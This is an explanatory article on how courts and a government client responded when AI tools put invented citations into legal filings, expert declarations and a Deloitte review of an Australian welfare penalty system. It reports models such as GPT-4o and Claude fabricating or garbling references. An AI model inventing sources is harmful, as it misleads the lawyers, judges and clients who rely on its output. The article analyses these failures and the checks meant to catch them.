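Anthony Hill, a former in-house lawyer at the software company Workday, sued the company for discrimination. In July 2025 the two sides filed a joint letter asking Kang to resolve a dispute about evidence. Katherine Cervantes, a relatively junior lawyer at the Webb Law Group, drafted and signed Hill's part. The signature block also named Lenden Webb, who owned the firm and supervised her.

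The letter cited a New York decision, *South Pointe Wholesale v. Vilardi*, that does not exist. Kang also found that the letter misrepresented a real case, and he ordered both lawyers to explain. Cervantes replied the same day that she had meant to cite a Kentucky decision of that name, and she implied that a "glitch" in Westlaw had garbled the citation. At the hearing she testified that she had been using Westlaw's CoCounsel for the first time. She had asked a paralegal to check the citations, and the paralegal had missed one. She now suggested that something had gone wrong in copying and pasting.

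In *Hill v. Workday* (2025), in the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the "Frankensteinian" citation looked to Kang like a hallucination. He did not believe that a copying error could have changed the court, date, docket number and database number all at once. He explained that he did not have to determine the citation's exact source, because Cervantes had filed the letter without checking it.

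Kang applied Rule 5.3 to the paralegal, not to CoCounsel. Cervantes could ask for help with checking but remained responsible for the result. Kang admonished her publicly, ordered four hours of training and made her circulate his order in the office. He imposed no fine, and gave her credit for answering promptly, accepting responsibility and being new to practice.

### Hill v. Workday: the managing partner

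Webb did not attend the August hearing, and sent no written explanation until 23 October, the day after Kang threatened him with sanctions. He declared that he had not thought the order was meant for him, because he had neither researched nor drafted the letter. At a second hearing he admitted that he had not read or checked the letter, or supervised Cervantes's use of the tool.

He had reason to trust Cervantes. She had worked with him for seven years, and the firm had run training on the misuse of AI before it started using CoCounsel. He had read the supplier's warning about accuracy, although a sales representative had assured him there was "no way" the product could hallucinate.

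Kang sanctioned Webb on 28 April 2026 in *Hill v. Workday*, a case in the US District Court for the Northern District of California. He wrote that a supervising lawyer should, at minimum, "read and understand the content of all pleadings and check citations". By then he treated it as undisputed that AI use had helped cause the false citation. He rejected Webb's description of the citation as a "single and isolated event", since one fabricated case is serious enough.

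Kang fined Webb $1,001, which he could not charge to the firm. Kang probably chose that amount because California lawyers must report most court sanctions of $1,000 or more to the State Bar. Webb also had to take four hours of training, half of it on supervision, and send the orders and his own explanations to the firm's lawyers and paralegals. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) called the case apparently rare because Kang punished Webb mainly for failing to oversee someone else.

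Because Rule 11 exempts disputes over the exchange of evidence, Kang relied on the court's inherent authority and its local rules, which incorporate California's professional rules. This makes the decision more relevant to work outside litigation, because the duty to supervise also applies when nobody has certified anything to a judge.

Kang's minimum goes beyond the words of Rule 5.1. The rule requires "reasonable efforts", and a supervisor might reasonably have a second associate check the citations. Kang accepted that delegation is often appropriate, but one of his lingering concerns was that Webb had described no procedure for checking citations himself. A firm with hundreds of lawyers could not operate if its managing partner had to read every filing. The order seems to allow for this, since it requires only "reasonable steps" from managers in general. The stricter duty falls on the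 lawyer supervising the particular case, who in a small firm may also be the manager. Other judges don't have to apply this stricter duty, but it is hard to see what lesser duty would have caught this error, since only the paralegal checked the citations.

Webb's training sessions had not caught it either, and written policies have also failed at other firms. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, an Alabama case that Kang discusses, a large firm had both training and an AI policy. Its practice group leader still put his name to motions with false citations that he had not checked. The judge considered a fine inadequate, reprimanded three lawyers and removed them from the case. In *Billups v. Louisville Municipal School District*, a Mississippi case that Feathers describes, a new associate used the AI tool Grok in breach of her firm's policy and drafted at least ten filings containing hallucinations. The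 court disqualified her and both her supervisors.

### Cassata: when the firm itself owes the duty

The Model Rules and California's version place the duty to supervise on individual lawyers. New York also places it on law firms, which must make reasonable efforts to ensure that their lawyers follow the rules and must ensure that the lawyers' work is adequately supervised. That difference determined who paid in *Cassata v. Michael Macrina Architect*, a lawsuit over a beach house that collapsed during construction.

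Maria-Eleni Kiousenterlis, an associate at the architect's law firm, Milber Makris Plousadis & Seiden, filed a brief with two nonexistent cases, an invented quotation and two real cases that did not support her argument. She had copied much of it from a brief in an unrelated lawsuit, in which the judge had already condemned the false cases. She denied using AI. Justice Linda Kevins doubted this, but as in *Hill*, whether the conduct deserved a sanction did not depend on whether AI was used.

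In *Cassata v Michael Macrina Architect, P.C* (Kevins, 2026), the supervising lawyer, Thomas Fleming, told the court that he did not "really know how to use any AI stuff". The firm had recently acquired the AI version of Westlaw. His admission became a ground for liability, because a lawyer who cannot use the firm's tool cannot properly supervise an associate's use of it. Fleming had also helped revise the associate's letter to the court, which apologised for "citation inaccuracies" without admitting that the cases did not exist.

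Kevins fined the two lawyers $1,000 each and ordered the firm to pay $8,000 towards the other side's legal costs. She struck out the brief but did not refer anyone for discipline. Fleming conceded that the AI rules in the firm's handbook may not have covered an associate who copied a brief that somebody else had written with AI. The same problem could arise in compliance work, where a consultant who reuses last year's assessment of a similar product may be copying a model's errors without having used a chatbot.

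The two judges were troubled by different failures. Webb knew about the tool's risks but had not read the letter. Fleming claimed to have reviewed the associate's work to some degree and seen nothing wrong, but did not understand the tool. To satisfy both judges, a supervisor would have to read the document and know how the software behind it tends to fail.

Kevins also undermined the ABA's suggestion that legal tools may need less checking. She quoted a December 2025 report by a New York court committee, which found that the AI versions of Westlaw and Lexis "fall well short of being fully trustworthy". The committee relied on 2024 tests by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford, who found hallucinations in 33% of the Westlaw tool's responses and 17% of the Lexis tool's. Those percentages are out of date because both products have changed since, but lawyers still have good reason to test their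 own tools, particularly after what the sales representative told Webb.

### A memo on an AI system's risk class

Suppose an American lawyer advises a company that sells recruitment software in the European Union. The software sorts the contents of CVs into a searchable database, and a new version puts applicants with the required qualifications at the top of the results. The company wants to know whether the new version is high-risk under the AI Act. The lawyer gives the product description to a language model, which drafts a memo concluding that the software is exempt because it only does preparatory work for a human recruiter.

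The memo contains several kinds of statement, and they need different checks:

| Statement in the draft | What would settle it |
|---|---|
| Annex III of the Act covers software that filters job applications | The text of the Act |
| High-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026 | The Act as amended in July 2026, which gives 2 December 2027 for this use |
| The European Commission's guidelines support the exemption | The guidelines, including whether they are still a draft |
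| The software only extracts and sorts text | The software itself, its test results and the engineers |
| Moving qualified applicants to the top is a preparatory task | The lawyer's own judgement |
| An authority is unlikely to disagree | The lawyer's own judgement |

Anyone with the official texts can check the first three rows in a few minutes. The second is a likely error because the date changed recently. The fourth is also factual, but no legal database contains the answer. The model's description of the product came from the company, which would like to be exempt, so the lawyer needs to see the product demonstrated or talk to the people who built it.

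A lawyer cannot check the last two rows just by looking something up. The lawyer can confirm that the Act exempts some preparatory tasks, but must still decide whether this feature is one. That means reading the whole article, establishing how the software affects an applicant's chances, and reaching a reasoned conclusion that the lawyer could defend without the draft. It is probably best to do this before reading the model's answer, since people find it hard to disagree with a plausible text.

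Reading the whole article matters because the draft may be wrong because of what it omits. Under Article 6 of the Act, a system that profiles people can never use the exemption. Profiling roughly means using personal data to evaluate someone automatically, for instance their performance at work. Ranking applicants by qualification could well count as profiling. If the memo omits profiling, its conclusion may be wrong even if every citation is accurate.

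A partner who did only the minimum Kang requires might miss this. Checking citations catches invented authorities, but the memo has none. The partner would have to "read and understand" the memo in a demanding sense, which includes asking whether it omits any law that matters. Kang was also writing about pleadings, not private memos. The ordinary professional rules on competence and supervision cover the memo, and their standard is what is reasonable.

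The ABA's contract example covers only part of the work. If the company had 200 products, the lawyer could test a model on a sample and then let it extract each product's stated purpose from the documentation. Deciding which products are high-risk is legal advice, and the committee did not allow lawyers to leave that to a model alone, however well it did on the sample. The lawyer should also tell the client about the model if its output will influence the classification, because that is a significant decision.

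These rules bind lawyers because lawyers can lose their licences for breaking them. A compliance consultant without a law licence could sell the company the same memo, and no bar association would have authority over how carefully the consultant checked it.

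## Expert evidence about AI written with AI: Kohls v. Ellison and Concord v. Anthropic

Bar associations have no authority over most expert witnesses, including that consultant. But a judge can exclude their evidence, which means refusing to consider it. Exclusion causes the expert some embarrassment, and the client may lose the case.

An expert's written evidence is also closer to a compliance assessment than a legal brief is. It states conclusions about facts, with reasons and sources, for a reader who often cannot judge them without help. In two American cases from 2025, experts signed declarations about AI that a language model had helped to write or format.

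### A note to self in a prompt

In 2023 Minnesota made it a crime to spread deepfakes (realistic fabricated recordings or images of people) to influence an election. Christopher Kohls, who makes political parodies, and Mary Franson, a state legislator who had shared one, sued in September 2024 on free speech grounds. They asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would stop the state enforcing the law while the case continued. Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general, responded on 1 November with declarations from two academics.

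One of them was Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor and an expert on technology and misinformation. His declaration was 12 pages long and had 15 citations, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford misinformation expert accused of using AI to fabricate court statement* (2024). He signed it under penalty of perjury, but two of the 15 sources did not exist.

Hancock explained the error in a second declaration, which Techdirt's *Professor Apologizes For Using Fake AI-Generated Citations* quotes at length. He had outlined his points in Word and pasted some of them into GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a request along the lines of "draft a short paragraph based on the following points". The points ended with "[cite]", his reminder to add a reference later. GPT-4o wrote the paragraph and replaced the reminder with an invented reference. Hancock pasted the result back into Word and edited it extensively,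 but with the reminder gone, nothing prompted him to look up the source. This happened in two paragraphs.

He was reconstructing his prompts from memory. The plaintiffs' lawyers pointed out that ChatGPT keeps logs, which would show exactly what he had typed and how much he had edited.

The errors were easy to find, even without any knowledge of deepfakes. One paragraph cited "Hwang et al., 2023" for the finding that people struggle to spot deepfakes even after a warning. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Apparent AI Hallucinations in AI Misinformation Expert's Court Filing Supporting Anti-AI-Misinformation Law* quotes the plaintiffs' account of trying to look up the article. Its DOI, a permanent link that publishers assign, led to an error page, and search engines had no trace of the title. The journal was real, but the cited pages contained other articles. Eugene Volokh, the law professor who wrote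 the post, then checked the remaining sources and found the second invented citation.

### Why the judge excluded everything Hancock wrote

Ellison's lawyers said they had not known about the false citations and asked to file a corrected declaration. Hancock stood by all his conclusions and said he had real sources for them.

The plaintiffs disputed this in Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Plaintiffs' Response Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Keith Ellison's Motion* (2024). Hancock had originally written that people are more likely to believe deepfake videos than false text. His replacement source was an editorial he had co-written, and the plaintiffs quoted its statement that people detect deception about equally well in text, audio and video. Hancock relied on a different passage, on why people may trust misleading video more. The two passages can both be right, because detecting lies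 is different from trusting a medium, but the editorial was more tentative than the sentence he cited it to support.

Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota did not need to settle that point. In her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, issued on 10 January 2025, she accepted that Hancock was qualified and had not meant to mislead anyone. She called his explanation plausible and did not fault him for using AI in research. She still excluded his whole declaration because citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court".

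The legal test made credibility especially important. Expert evidence at trial must satisfy Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, often called the *Daubert* test after a Supreme Court case, which requires reliable methods. The rules are looser at the injunction stage, so Provinzino considered each expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility". It troubled her that Hancock normally checks the citations in his academic articles with reference software but had not done so for a sworn statement. She would not accept false statements in such a document, "innocent or not".

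She ruled in one sentence that the request to substitute a corrected version was moot, because she would not consider Hancock's testimony at all. The state had told her that it would not object to her excluding the original if she refused the corrected one.

The exclusion probably did the state little harm. Provinzino kept the declaration of the other expert, Jevin West of the University of Washington, which covered similar topics, and she denied the injunction the same day.

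### What the appeal decided

On 9 February 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the refusal of the injunction. The plaintiffs had appealed only that refusal, because they had already won the exclusion of Hancock's evidence. At least one tracker of AI cases, Legal AI Governance's *Kohls v. Ellison*, is therefore misleading in listing the exclusion order as affirmed.

The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) quotes the appeals court's reasons, which did not concern expert evidence. Kohls labelled his videos as parody, so the law did not cover them and he had no standing to sue. Franson had standing but had waited sixteen months. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), the court later declined to rehear the case, which is on hold for possible coordination with a similar lawsuit by X Corp. Provinzino's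 order on Hancock therefore remains one trial judge's decision, and other judges can choose whether to follow it.

### A real article with a false title

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, the invented reference came from Claude, the defendant's own product. Music publishers accuse Anthropic of infringing copyright in song lyrics, and they wanted records of users' prompts and Claude's responses. The publishers asked for a sample of 25 million records and Anthropic offered 1 million, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025).

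Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, supported the smaller number in a declaration filed on 30 April 2025. The dispute came down to the margin of error. Both sides expected about 60 records in every million to be relevant. A relative margin of 25%, which Chen proposed, would put the estimate within 15 of that figure either way, while the publishers' 5% would put it within 3. The usual formula for the sample size is

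n = z²(1 − p) / (ε²p)

where p is the expected share (0.00006), ε is the relative margin and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. It gives about 1.0 million records for a margin of 25% and 25.6 million for 5%.

Chen's lawyers at Latham & Watkins wanted a published source for her margin. An associate used Google to find an article in *The American Statistician* by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke, which recommends margins between 10% and 50% for rare events. Another associate, Ivana Dukanovic, gave Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted legal citation. Dukanovic (2025) told the court in *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* that Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors.

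The firm's lawyers clicked on the link in the footnote, read the article and confirmed that it supported Chen's statement. They also corrected the volume and page numbers. But they did not notice that the title and authors at the top of the article differed from those in the footnote, and they missed wording errors that Claude had introduced into two other references. Checking whether a source supports a claim is usually harder than checking its title and authors, and it would have caught most of the errors in the Kansas patent brief, but it did not catch the errors here.

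The publishers' lawyer raised the citation at a hearing on 13 May, after hearing from one of the supposed authors that the paper did not exist. He called the citation a "complete fabrication", PYMNTS reported, and thought Chen had probably used Claude for her analysis. Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen called it "a very serious and grave issue" (Fortune, 2025), but gave Anthropic two days to investigate before deciding anything.

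She ruled on the matter in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), where she considered it serious, "if not quite so grave as it at first appeared". She struck paragraph 9 of Chen's declaration, which relied on the article, and kept the rest. She added that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration and had been a factor in her conclusion.

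She was less forgiving of the law firm's check, and did not see how a person comparing the citation with the article could have missed a completely different title. The presiding judge's standing order also required lead trial counsel to certify that they had personally verified any AI-generated content, and nobody had done so.

The loss of credibility did not clearly hurt Anthropic. At the hearing, the publishers' expert had accepted any margin of error from 5% to 25%, and Chen had accepted any from 10% to 50%. Van Keulen chose about 11.3%, where the two ranges overlap, and ordered Anthropic to produce 5 million records, five times what it had offered and a fifth of what the publishers wanted. She had struck Chen's paragraph on margins of error, but she still used the range Chen gave at the hearing.

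### Ledoux v. Outliers: losing the case

A more recent decision shows how serious the consequences of exclusion can be. JoAnn Ledoux (also spelled LeDoux and LeDouxx), an Army nurse, claimed that amphetamines in a supplement had made her fail a drug test and led to a court-martial. She sued the companies behind the supplement in federal court in Tacoma. The same court fined her lawyer in July 2026 for dozens of inaccurate citations.

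The defendants' lawyers had listed the errors in tables, including ten faulty citations in a report by one of her experts. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order to Show Cause* (2026) describes one that gave the wrong title, author, journal and year for a real forensic science article, an error similar to the one in *Concord*. A second expert's report contained the same citations with the same mistakes. Judge Tiffany Cartwright suspected that the lawyer had been so involved in drafting both reports that the experts were no longer independent.

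The lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI at a hearing on 11 February 2026, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). She later conceded that she had helped prepare the reports and that two AI tools had produced the citations. The experts had apparently not checked the citations either.

On 18 August 2026 the court considered the defendants' request for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial because one side lacks the evidence to win. Ledoux's lawyer had answered the request with an expert report. NWSidebar's *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* reports that the court found the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702 because of several hallucinated citations, and that it repeated Provinzino's phrase about shattered credibility. Without the expert, Ledoux did not have enough evidence for a trial, so the court permanently dismissed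 her remaining claims. It had already rejected those about amphetamines.

### Why the remedies differed

| Case | What was false | Who used the model | What the judge removed | Effect on the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls* | Two invented articles; wrong authors for a third | The expert | The whole declaration | Little; the state won the ruling anyway |
| *Concord* | Title and authors of a real article | The expert's lawyer | One paragraph | Hard to detect |
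| *Ledoux* | Several citations in an expert report | Ledoux's lawyer | The whole report | Dismissal |

Van Keulen explained her milder order by comparing it with *Kohls*, which the publishers had quoted to her. Provinzino had criticised experts who give up their own judgement for "ready-made, AI-generated answers". Van Keulen reasoned that this criticism did not apply to Chen's declaration, because a person had found the article and the footnote linked to it. Anyone who clicked on the link would reach the evidence, whereas Hancock's readers reached an error page.

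This distinction is sound, but the two cases are more alike than it suggests. Hancock also had real articles in mind, and Chen also signed a declaration that named a nonexistent one. It helped Chen, too, that her lawyer made the mistake and that she testified at the hearing, where the judge could test her opinion against that of the publishers' expert. Provinzino had only Hancock's written statements to assess.

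The stage of the case explains much of the difference in effect. Provinzino could decide the injunction without hearing from Hancock, and van Keulen had to set some sample size whatever she thought of Chen. But a plaintiff facing summary judgment has to produce admissible evidence, so losing an expert can end the case.

### Should a false source sink a sound finding?

Hancock said that his conclusions were right and only the references were wrong. Provinzino was willing to assume this but still excluded his testimony. There is a good case for excluding it, because judges cannot repeat an expert's research and must rely on the expert to have done it carefully. A citation to a nonexistent article shows that the author did not look at that source before signing, and gives the reader reason to wonder about the other thirteen citations. In *Plaintiffs' Reply Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion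 to Exclude* (Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, 2024), the plaintiffs complained that Hancock treated citations like ornaments that he could swap without affecting the Christmas tree.

Accepting corrections too readily would also reward carelessness. An expert who skipped the checks would lose nothing if the errors went unnoticed, and could simply replace them if the other side found them. The replacement may also differ in meaning. In a corrected motion, Ledoux's lawyer replaced an invented quotation about supplements being "uniquely prone" to a chemical change with a real one about amphetamines degrading over time. Kim (2026), a lawyer at Dechert, advises defence lawyers to examine such corrections as closely as the original filing.

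The opposing view is that a statement can be true even if its reference is bad, and that courts should judge the substance separately. Exclusion can deprive a court of useful evidence and harm the client. Ledoux lost her remaining claims partly because of citations she had no part in writing.

One ruling in the litigation over the blood-pressure drug valsartan took this approach, according to The Volokh Conspiracy (2025). It allowed a toxicologist, Dr Sawyer, to testify despite AI-invented citations in his report, because there were "good grounds" for his opinions and a jury could decide how far to believe him. The defendants appealed, but the district judge ended the case in their favour for other reasons, without deciding the point.

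Provinzino relied on a similar principle when she kept West's declaration, noting that weaknesses in the factual basis of an expert's opinion normally affect its weight rather than its admissibility. Her stricter treatment of Hancock is easier to defend because there was no jury. She weighed the evidence herself, so giving his no weight would have had the same result as excluding it. The case for letting the expert testify is stronger at a jury trial, where the other side can ask about the false sources in front of the jurors.

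Judging a finding separately from its citations works best when someone can test the finding without trusting its author. Anyone can put Chen's numbers into the formula and get her sample size. Hancock's view that truthful replies cannot undo the harm of deepfakes rested on his reading of a large literature, so a judge who no longer trusts that reading has little other reason to accept the view. A compliance assessment of a CV screener will contain both kinds of statement. An engineer can recalculate the error rates, but the assessor's opinion that recruiters have adequate control over the software is harder to test. An invented source elsewhere in the report should therefore count more heavily against that opinion than against the error rates.

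### What lawyers should ask their experts

Provinzino accepted that Ellison's lawyers had not known about the fake citations, but reminded them that Rule 11 made them responsible for what they filed. She suggested that a reasonable inquiry "may now require attorneys to ask their witnesses whether they have used AI", and how they verified what it produced. Drug & Device Law Blog's *Who Is the Expert When Expert Witnesses Use AI* (2026) describes this as an obligation, although she wrote only that it "may" be required. Because her suggestion is now well known, a careful lawyer would ask anyway.

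It would be a real change, because courts have traditionally let lawyers rely on an expert's opinion without much checking, as Brewster explains in *Egregious Errors in Expert Evidence* (Louisiana Law Review). He recommends that lawyers ask about AI and confirm that every cited source exists and says what the expert claims. They could limit AI use in the expert's contract, or pay a second expert to review the report if the client can afford it. He warns that having another AI tool check the report may be circular.

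Two other cases suggest that a lawyer should also ask whether the expert reached the opinion before consulting a model, and whether the prompts still exist. In *Matter of Weber*, a New York trust dispute from 2024, an expert had used a chatbot to double-check his calculations but could not remember his prompts or explain how it reached its answers. The judge rejected his valuation, for this and other reasons, and held that lawyers must disclose AI use in expert evidence. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), a federal judge in New York allowed testimony from an expert who had written his report from decades of experience and only then asked a model to confirm it. Greenberg Traurig's *Expert Testimony in the Age of Generative AI* treats that order of work as crucial.

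These questions would probably have exposed Hancock's problem, if he had remembered using GPT-4o for those paragraphs. They would not have exposed the problem in *Concord*, because Chen's lawyer had used AI for the citation and Chen could truthfully have said that she had not. In *Ledoux*, the lawyer also contributed to the reports. Experts have as much reason to ask their lawyers about AI use, and to check the final text against the sources after everyone else has finished editing it.

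## Deloitte's review of an Australian automated welfare penalty system

Consultants' reports rarely reach a judge, so when a language model puts invented sources into one, the client has to decide what to do. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) hired the consulting firm Deloitte Australia for about A$440,000 (US$290,000) to review the computer system that automates its welfare penalties. The finished report cited nonexistent research papers and misquoted a court judgment, according to 1News' *Deloitte to partially refund Australian govt for AI errors in report* (2025).

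The system Deloitte assessed was rule-based software, not a language model. The Targeted Compliance Framework, introduced in 2018, covers people who must look for work in return for benefits. The organisations that help them find jobs report missed appointments and other failures, and the software then applies demerit points and suspends payments. People who keep missing their obligations can lose one week's payment, then two, and then the whole benefit, with a four-week wait before they can receive it again. About 641,000 people a month had such obligations in late 2024.

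DEWR wanted to know whether the penalty system followed the law and government policy. Deloitte delivered its *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* in June 2025 and a longer Final Report on 4 July. The law requires an official to make an active decision before some penalties, but Deloitte found no evidence that the software had ever allowed for one. In the Statement, Deloitte concluded that it could not provide assurance about the software's decisions. Despite its title, the Statement is not an attestation, because Deloitte did not work to Australian auditing standards. Deloitte also said it was not giving legal advice, although the main question was whether the software complied with an Act.

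### Code analysis and citations

Deloitte explained its use of AI in a letter dated 2 September 2025, which the Department of Finance (2025) released under freedom of information law. Deloitte had used language models for two jobs.

One was analysing the system's code. Deloitte proposed this to DEWR in advance, listing the risks and safeguards, and DEWR agreed to a set of ChatGPT-based tools running on its own cloud account.

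At the end of the project, staff also used ChatGPT and MyAssist, Deloitte's in-house chatbot, to shorten a summary of a court case and to "complete and format" the citations. DEWR had not agreed to this. Formatting citations is clerical, but a model asked to complete them may invent the missing details, as happened with Hancock's "[cite]" reminder in *Kohls*.

### What Chris Rudge found

Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, checked the citations and alerted the press. Emails released by DEWR (2025) include the questions a journalist then sent. The Final Report attributed two books to the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford that she never wrote, and cited one of them six times with various page numbers. It also attributed a nonexistent law journal article to Carolyn Adams and gave the wrong title for a real one by Terry Carney.

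The false quotation concerned *Amato v Commonwealth*, a leading case on "robodebt", an earlier automated scheme that claimed unlawful welfare debts. Deloitte attributed two sentences to paragraphs 25 and 26 of the judge's order, but the order has no such paragraphs. Deloitte also misspelled the judge's name.

DEWR had looked at the references before accepting the report, but nobody seems to have asked whether the cited books existed. On 1 July an official sent Deloitte twelve formatting corrections, nine about broken links and three about page numbers.

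After the press enquiry, officials went through both documents line by line and marked more than 40 entries in the Final Report for review. Some had only a wrong year or an outdated link, but officials could not find the sources cited in others. One footnote cited a range of sections of the Social Security (Administration) Act that do not exist, a serious mistake in a review of whether software follows that Act. The officials also missed an error when they approved a citation to an article by Carney that the Statement had placed in the wrong law journal.

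### What Deloitte disclosed

On 22 August, the day of the first enquiry, Deloitte assured DEWR in writing that the errors were "limited to the footnotes and Reference list only". Five days later, the journalist raised the *Amato* quotation, which was in the main text.

In its September letter, Deloitte told the Department of Finance that generative AI had caused the errors and that DEWR knew this. But Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at DEWR, wrote in correspondence released by DEWR (2025) that "at no point" had anyone told her department that AI was the cause. She added that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

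DEWR published a revised report on 3 October. BusinessNow's *Deloitte Caught Using Hallucinating AI In Report For Australian Government* quotes the new methodology section, which discloses a set of tools based on "Azure OpenAI GPT-4o". DEWR had approved this use of AI, which was for analysing code. Deloitte blamed the errors on chatbots that had worked on the citations, but its list of changes does not mention disclosing their use.

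This misled even careful readers. According to RealKM's *Deloitte AI report* (2025), Rudge took the new passage as a confession that Deloitte had used AI for "a core analytical task" without disclosing it. He was right that Deloitte had not told the public in the first version, but he could not have known that the client had agreed. A useful disclosure would have listed each task, the tool used for it and who checked the output.

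### Were the recommendations unaffected?

Deloitte wrote in the revised report that its updates "in no way impact or affect the substantive content, findings, and recommendations" (Fortune, 2025). DEWR also said the substance was unaffected. Rudge replied that nobody could trust the recommendations because "the core analysis was done by an AI". Hancock's defence in *Kohls* was similar to Deloitte's, but the judge there could disregard his evidence, while DEWR still had to repair its software.

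Whether Deloitte is right depends on the finding, because they rest on different evidence:

| Statement in the review | Main evidence | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Three known errors affected at least 1,326 people | DEWR's public statements | Yes |
| The software penalised people without a decision the law requires | The Act, internal guidance and the software | Partly |
| The code contains thousands of duplicative, conflicting and overly complex lines | Code analysis and staff interviews | No, because the code and interviews are not public |
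| A modular redesign would handle complex cases better | Deloitte's reasoning, with Carney's article in support | The argument, yes; the article's support for it is disputed |

Deloitte's central legal finding is probably sound. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about the federal government, investigated the same system separately in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*. The Ombudsman found the benefit cancellations unlawful, according to Austaxpolicy's *Final Report Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*. According to an internal DEWR briefing, the two reviews had themes in common, including poor alignment with the law. DEWR itself had paused several kinds of penalty before Deloitte finished its review.

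But a client pays for an assurance review so that it does not have to re-establish the facts itself. If readers trust Deloitte's conclusion because the Ombudsman reached a similar one, the review has added little on that point. The defence would also be much more worrying if Deloitte had approved the software, because a false approval could have let wrongful penalties continue.

The code findings are harder to judge. They do not depend on the false citations, so correcting the footnotes does not affect them. To check them, a reader would need the code, the model's output and a record of how engineers had tested that output. Deloitte told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the output of both the code tools and MyAssist but had missed some errors. It did not say whether any of those errors were in the code analysis. Six weeks later, its chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised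 in a letter (Deloitte, 2025) and wrote that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

The recommendations drawn from academic work have the weakest support. Deloitte first proposed replacing all six references to the invented Crawford book with the same real chapter, without page numbers. It also suggested replacing the invented Adams article on lessons from social security with a real article about the structure of the information commissioner's office. If Deloitte could cite such different sources for the same sentence, the sentence probably never depended on any of them.

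The Statement has the same problem. In the June version, a footnote on the literature that Deloitte had reviewed listed two works, one of which was invented. The September version lists nine works. Deloitte also wrote there that it had "not attempted to verify these sources independently" unless it noted otherwise.

Karp, a journalist at the Australian Financial Review, reported new citation errors in the revised report, and two academics questioned whether their own work was relevant to it. DEWR replaced that report with a third version on 3 February 2026, according to its page for the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025).

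The revised Statement still contains an arithmetic error that readers can find without checking its sources. It reports about 194,670 payment suspensions from October to December 2024, "or on average, 48,667 per month". That divides the total by four, but the period is three months, so the average should be about 64,890. The figure is only background and no recommendation depends on it, but the error shows that Deloitte's corrections were not a full check of the content.

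Deloitte called the check behind those corrections an independent review, but the firm's own chief risk officer directed it. Deloitte also sent DEWR a copy with every change marked, under the subject line "Not for distribution". Publishing that copy would have shown readers the changes, but they would still have needed a list linking each recommendation to its evidence, and somebody outside Deloitte with access to the unpublished files.

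### A refund instead of a fine

On 8 September, Rishniw asked Deloitte to return the final instalment. She argued that the payment was for a report of professional quality, and that Deloitte had not delivered one. Deloitte repaid A$97,587 (roughly US$64,000), about 22% of the fee.

The refund was more than five times the fines in the Kansas patent case, but its size depended on how the contract had divided the fee, not on how serious the errors were. If the final instalment had been 5% of the fee, the refund for the same report would have been much smaller. DEWR also kept the report, whereas courts struck out briefs and excluded expert evidence.

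Deloitte may have suffered more from the damage to its reputation. The Department of Finance wrote to every federal agency that had hired the firm in the past year to ask about the quality of its work, and asked Deloitte how it knew that similar errors had not gone undetected elsewhere (Australian Financial Review, *Deloitte partner exits over AI error-riddled report*, 2025). By then, Deloitte was facing similar accusations over a report for a Canadian provincial government.

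For Deloitte, exclusion from government work would be the closest equivalent to a lawyer losing admission to a court. Australia's Supplier Code of Conduct allows agencies to exclude a supplier, require it to fix problems or cancel its contract, according to the Department of Finance's *Integrity in Procurement* (2026). In December 2025 the Department of Finance was still examining whether Deloitte had breached the code, and DEWR said it might seek more money if it had. The Department of Finance was also reviewing the firm's place on a list of approved suppliers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025). A later briefing recorded no breaches of the code, but it covered only consultancy contracts of A$2 million or more, which excluded Deloitte's contract for this review.

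The government has used such measures with other firms. It suspended the research company McNair from the same supplier panel for just over a year from August 2024. International Accounting Bulletin reported that KPMG Australia, a rival of Deloitte, entered a pause on new federal contracts in June 2026 during a government review.

Individuals at Deloitte faced much less public scrutiny than the lawyers. The Kansas order names all five lawyers, whereas the Australian Financial Review did not name the Deloitte partner responsible, and the released letters have the names blacked out. The newspaper's source said the partner was "retiring" in December 2025, and DEWR's secretary believed that the firm had disciplined staff.

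Management consultants do not need a licence, so no regulator could revoke one. Such firms also do work that requires registration. A Department of Finance briefing records that, in a separate scandal, a professional board ended the tax agent registration of Thomas Seymour, a former head of PwC Australia. A consultant who is also an accountant may answer to an accounting body, but somebody would first have to identify the person and complain.

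### New terms on AI

Australia had already started writing contract terms on AI before the errors came to light. *Legal update no. 327* (2025), from the government's law firm, AGS, describes model clauses issued in March 2025 for suppliers that use AI in their services. The clauses came three months after Deloitte's contract, and agencies did not have to use them, as Dawson, Clarke and colleagues (2025) pointed out. DEWR also has a framework for assessing how outside organisations use AI.

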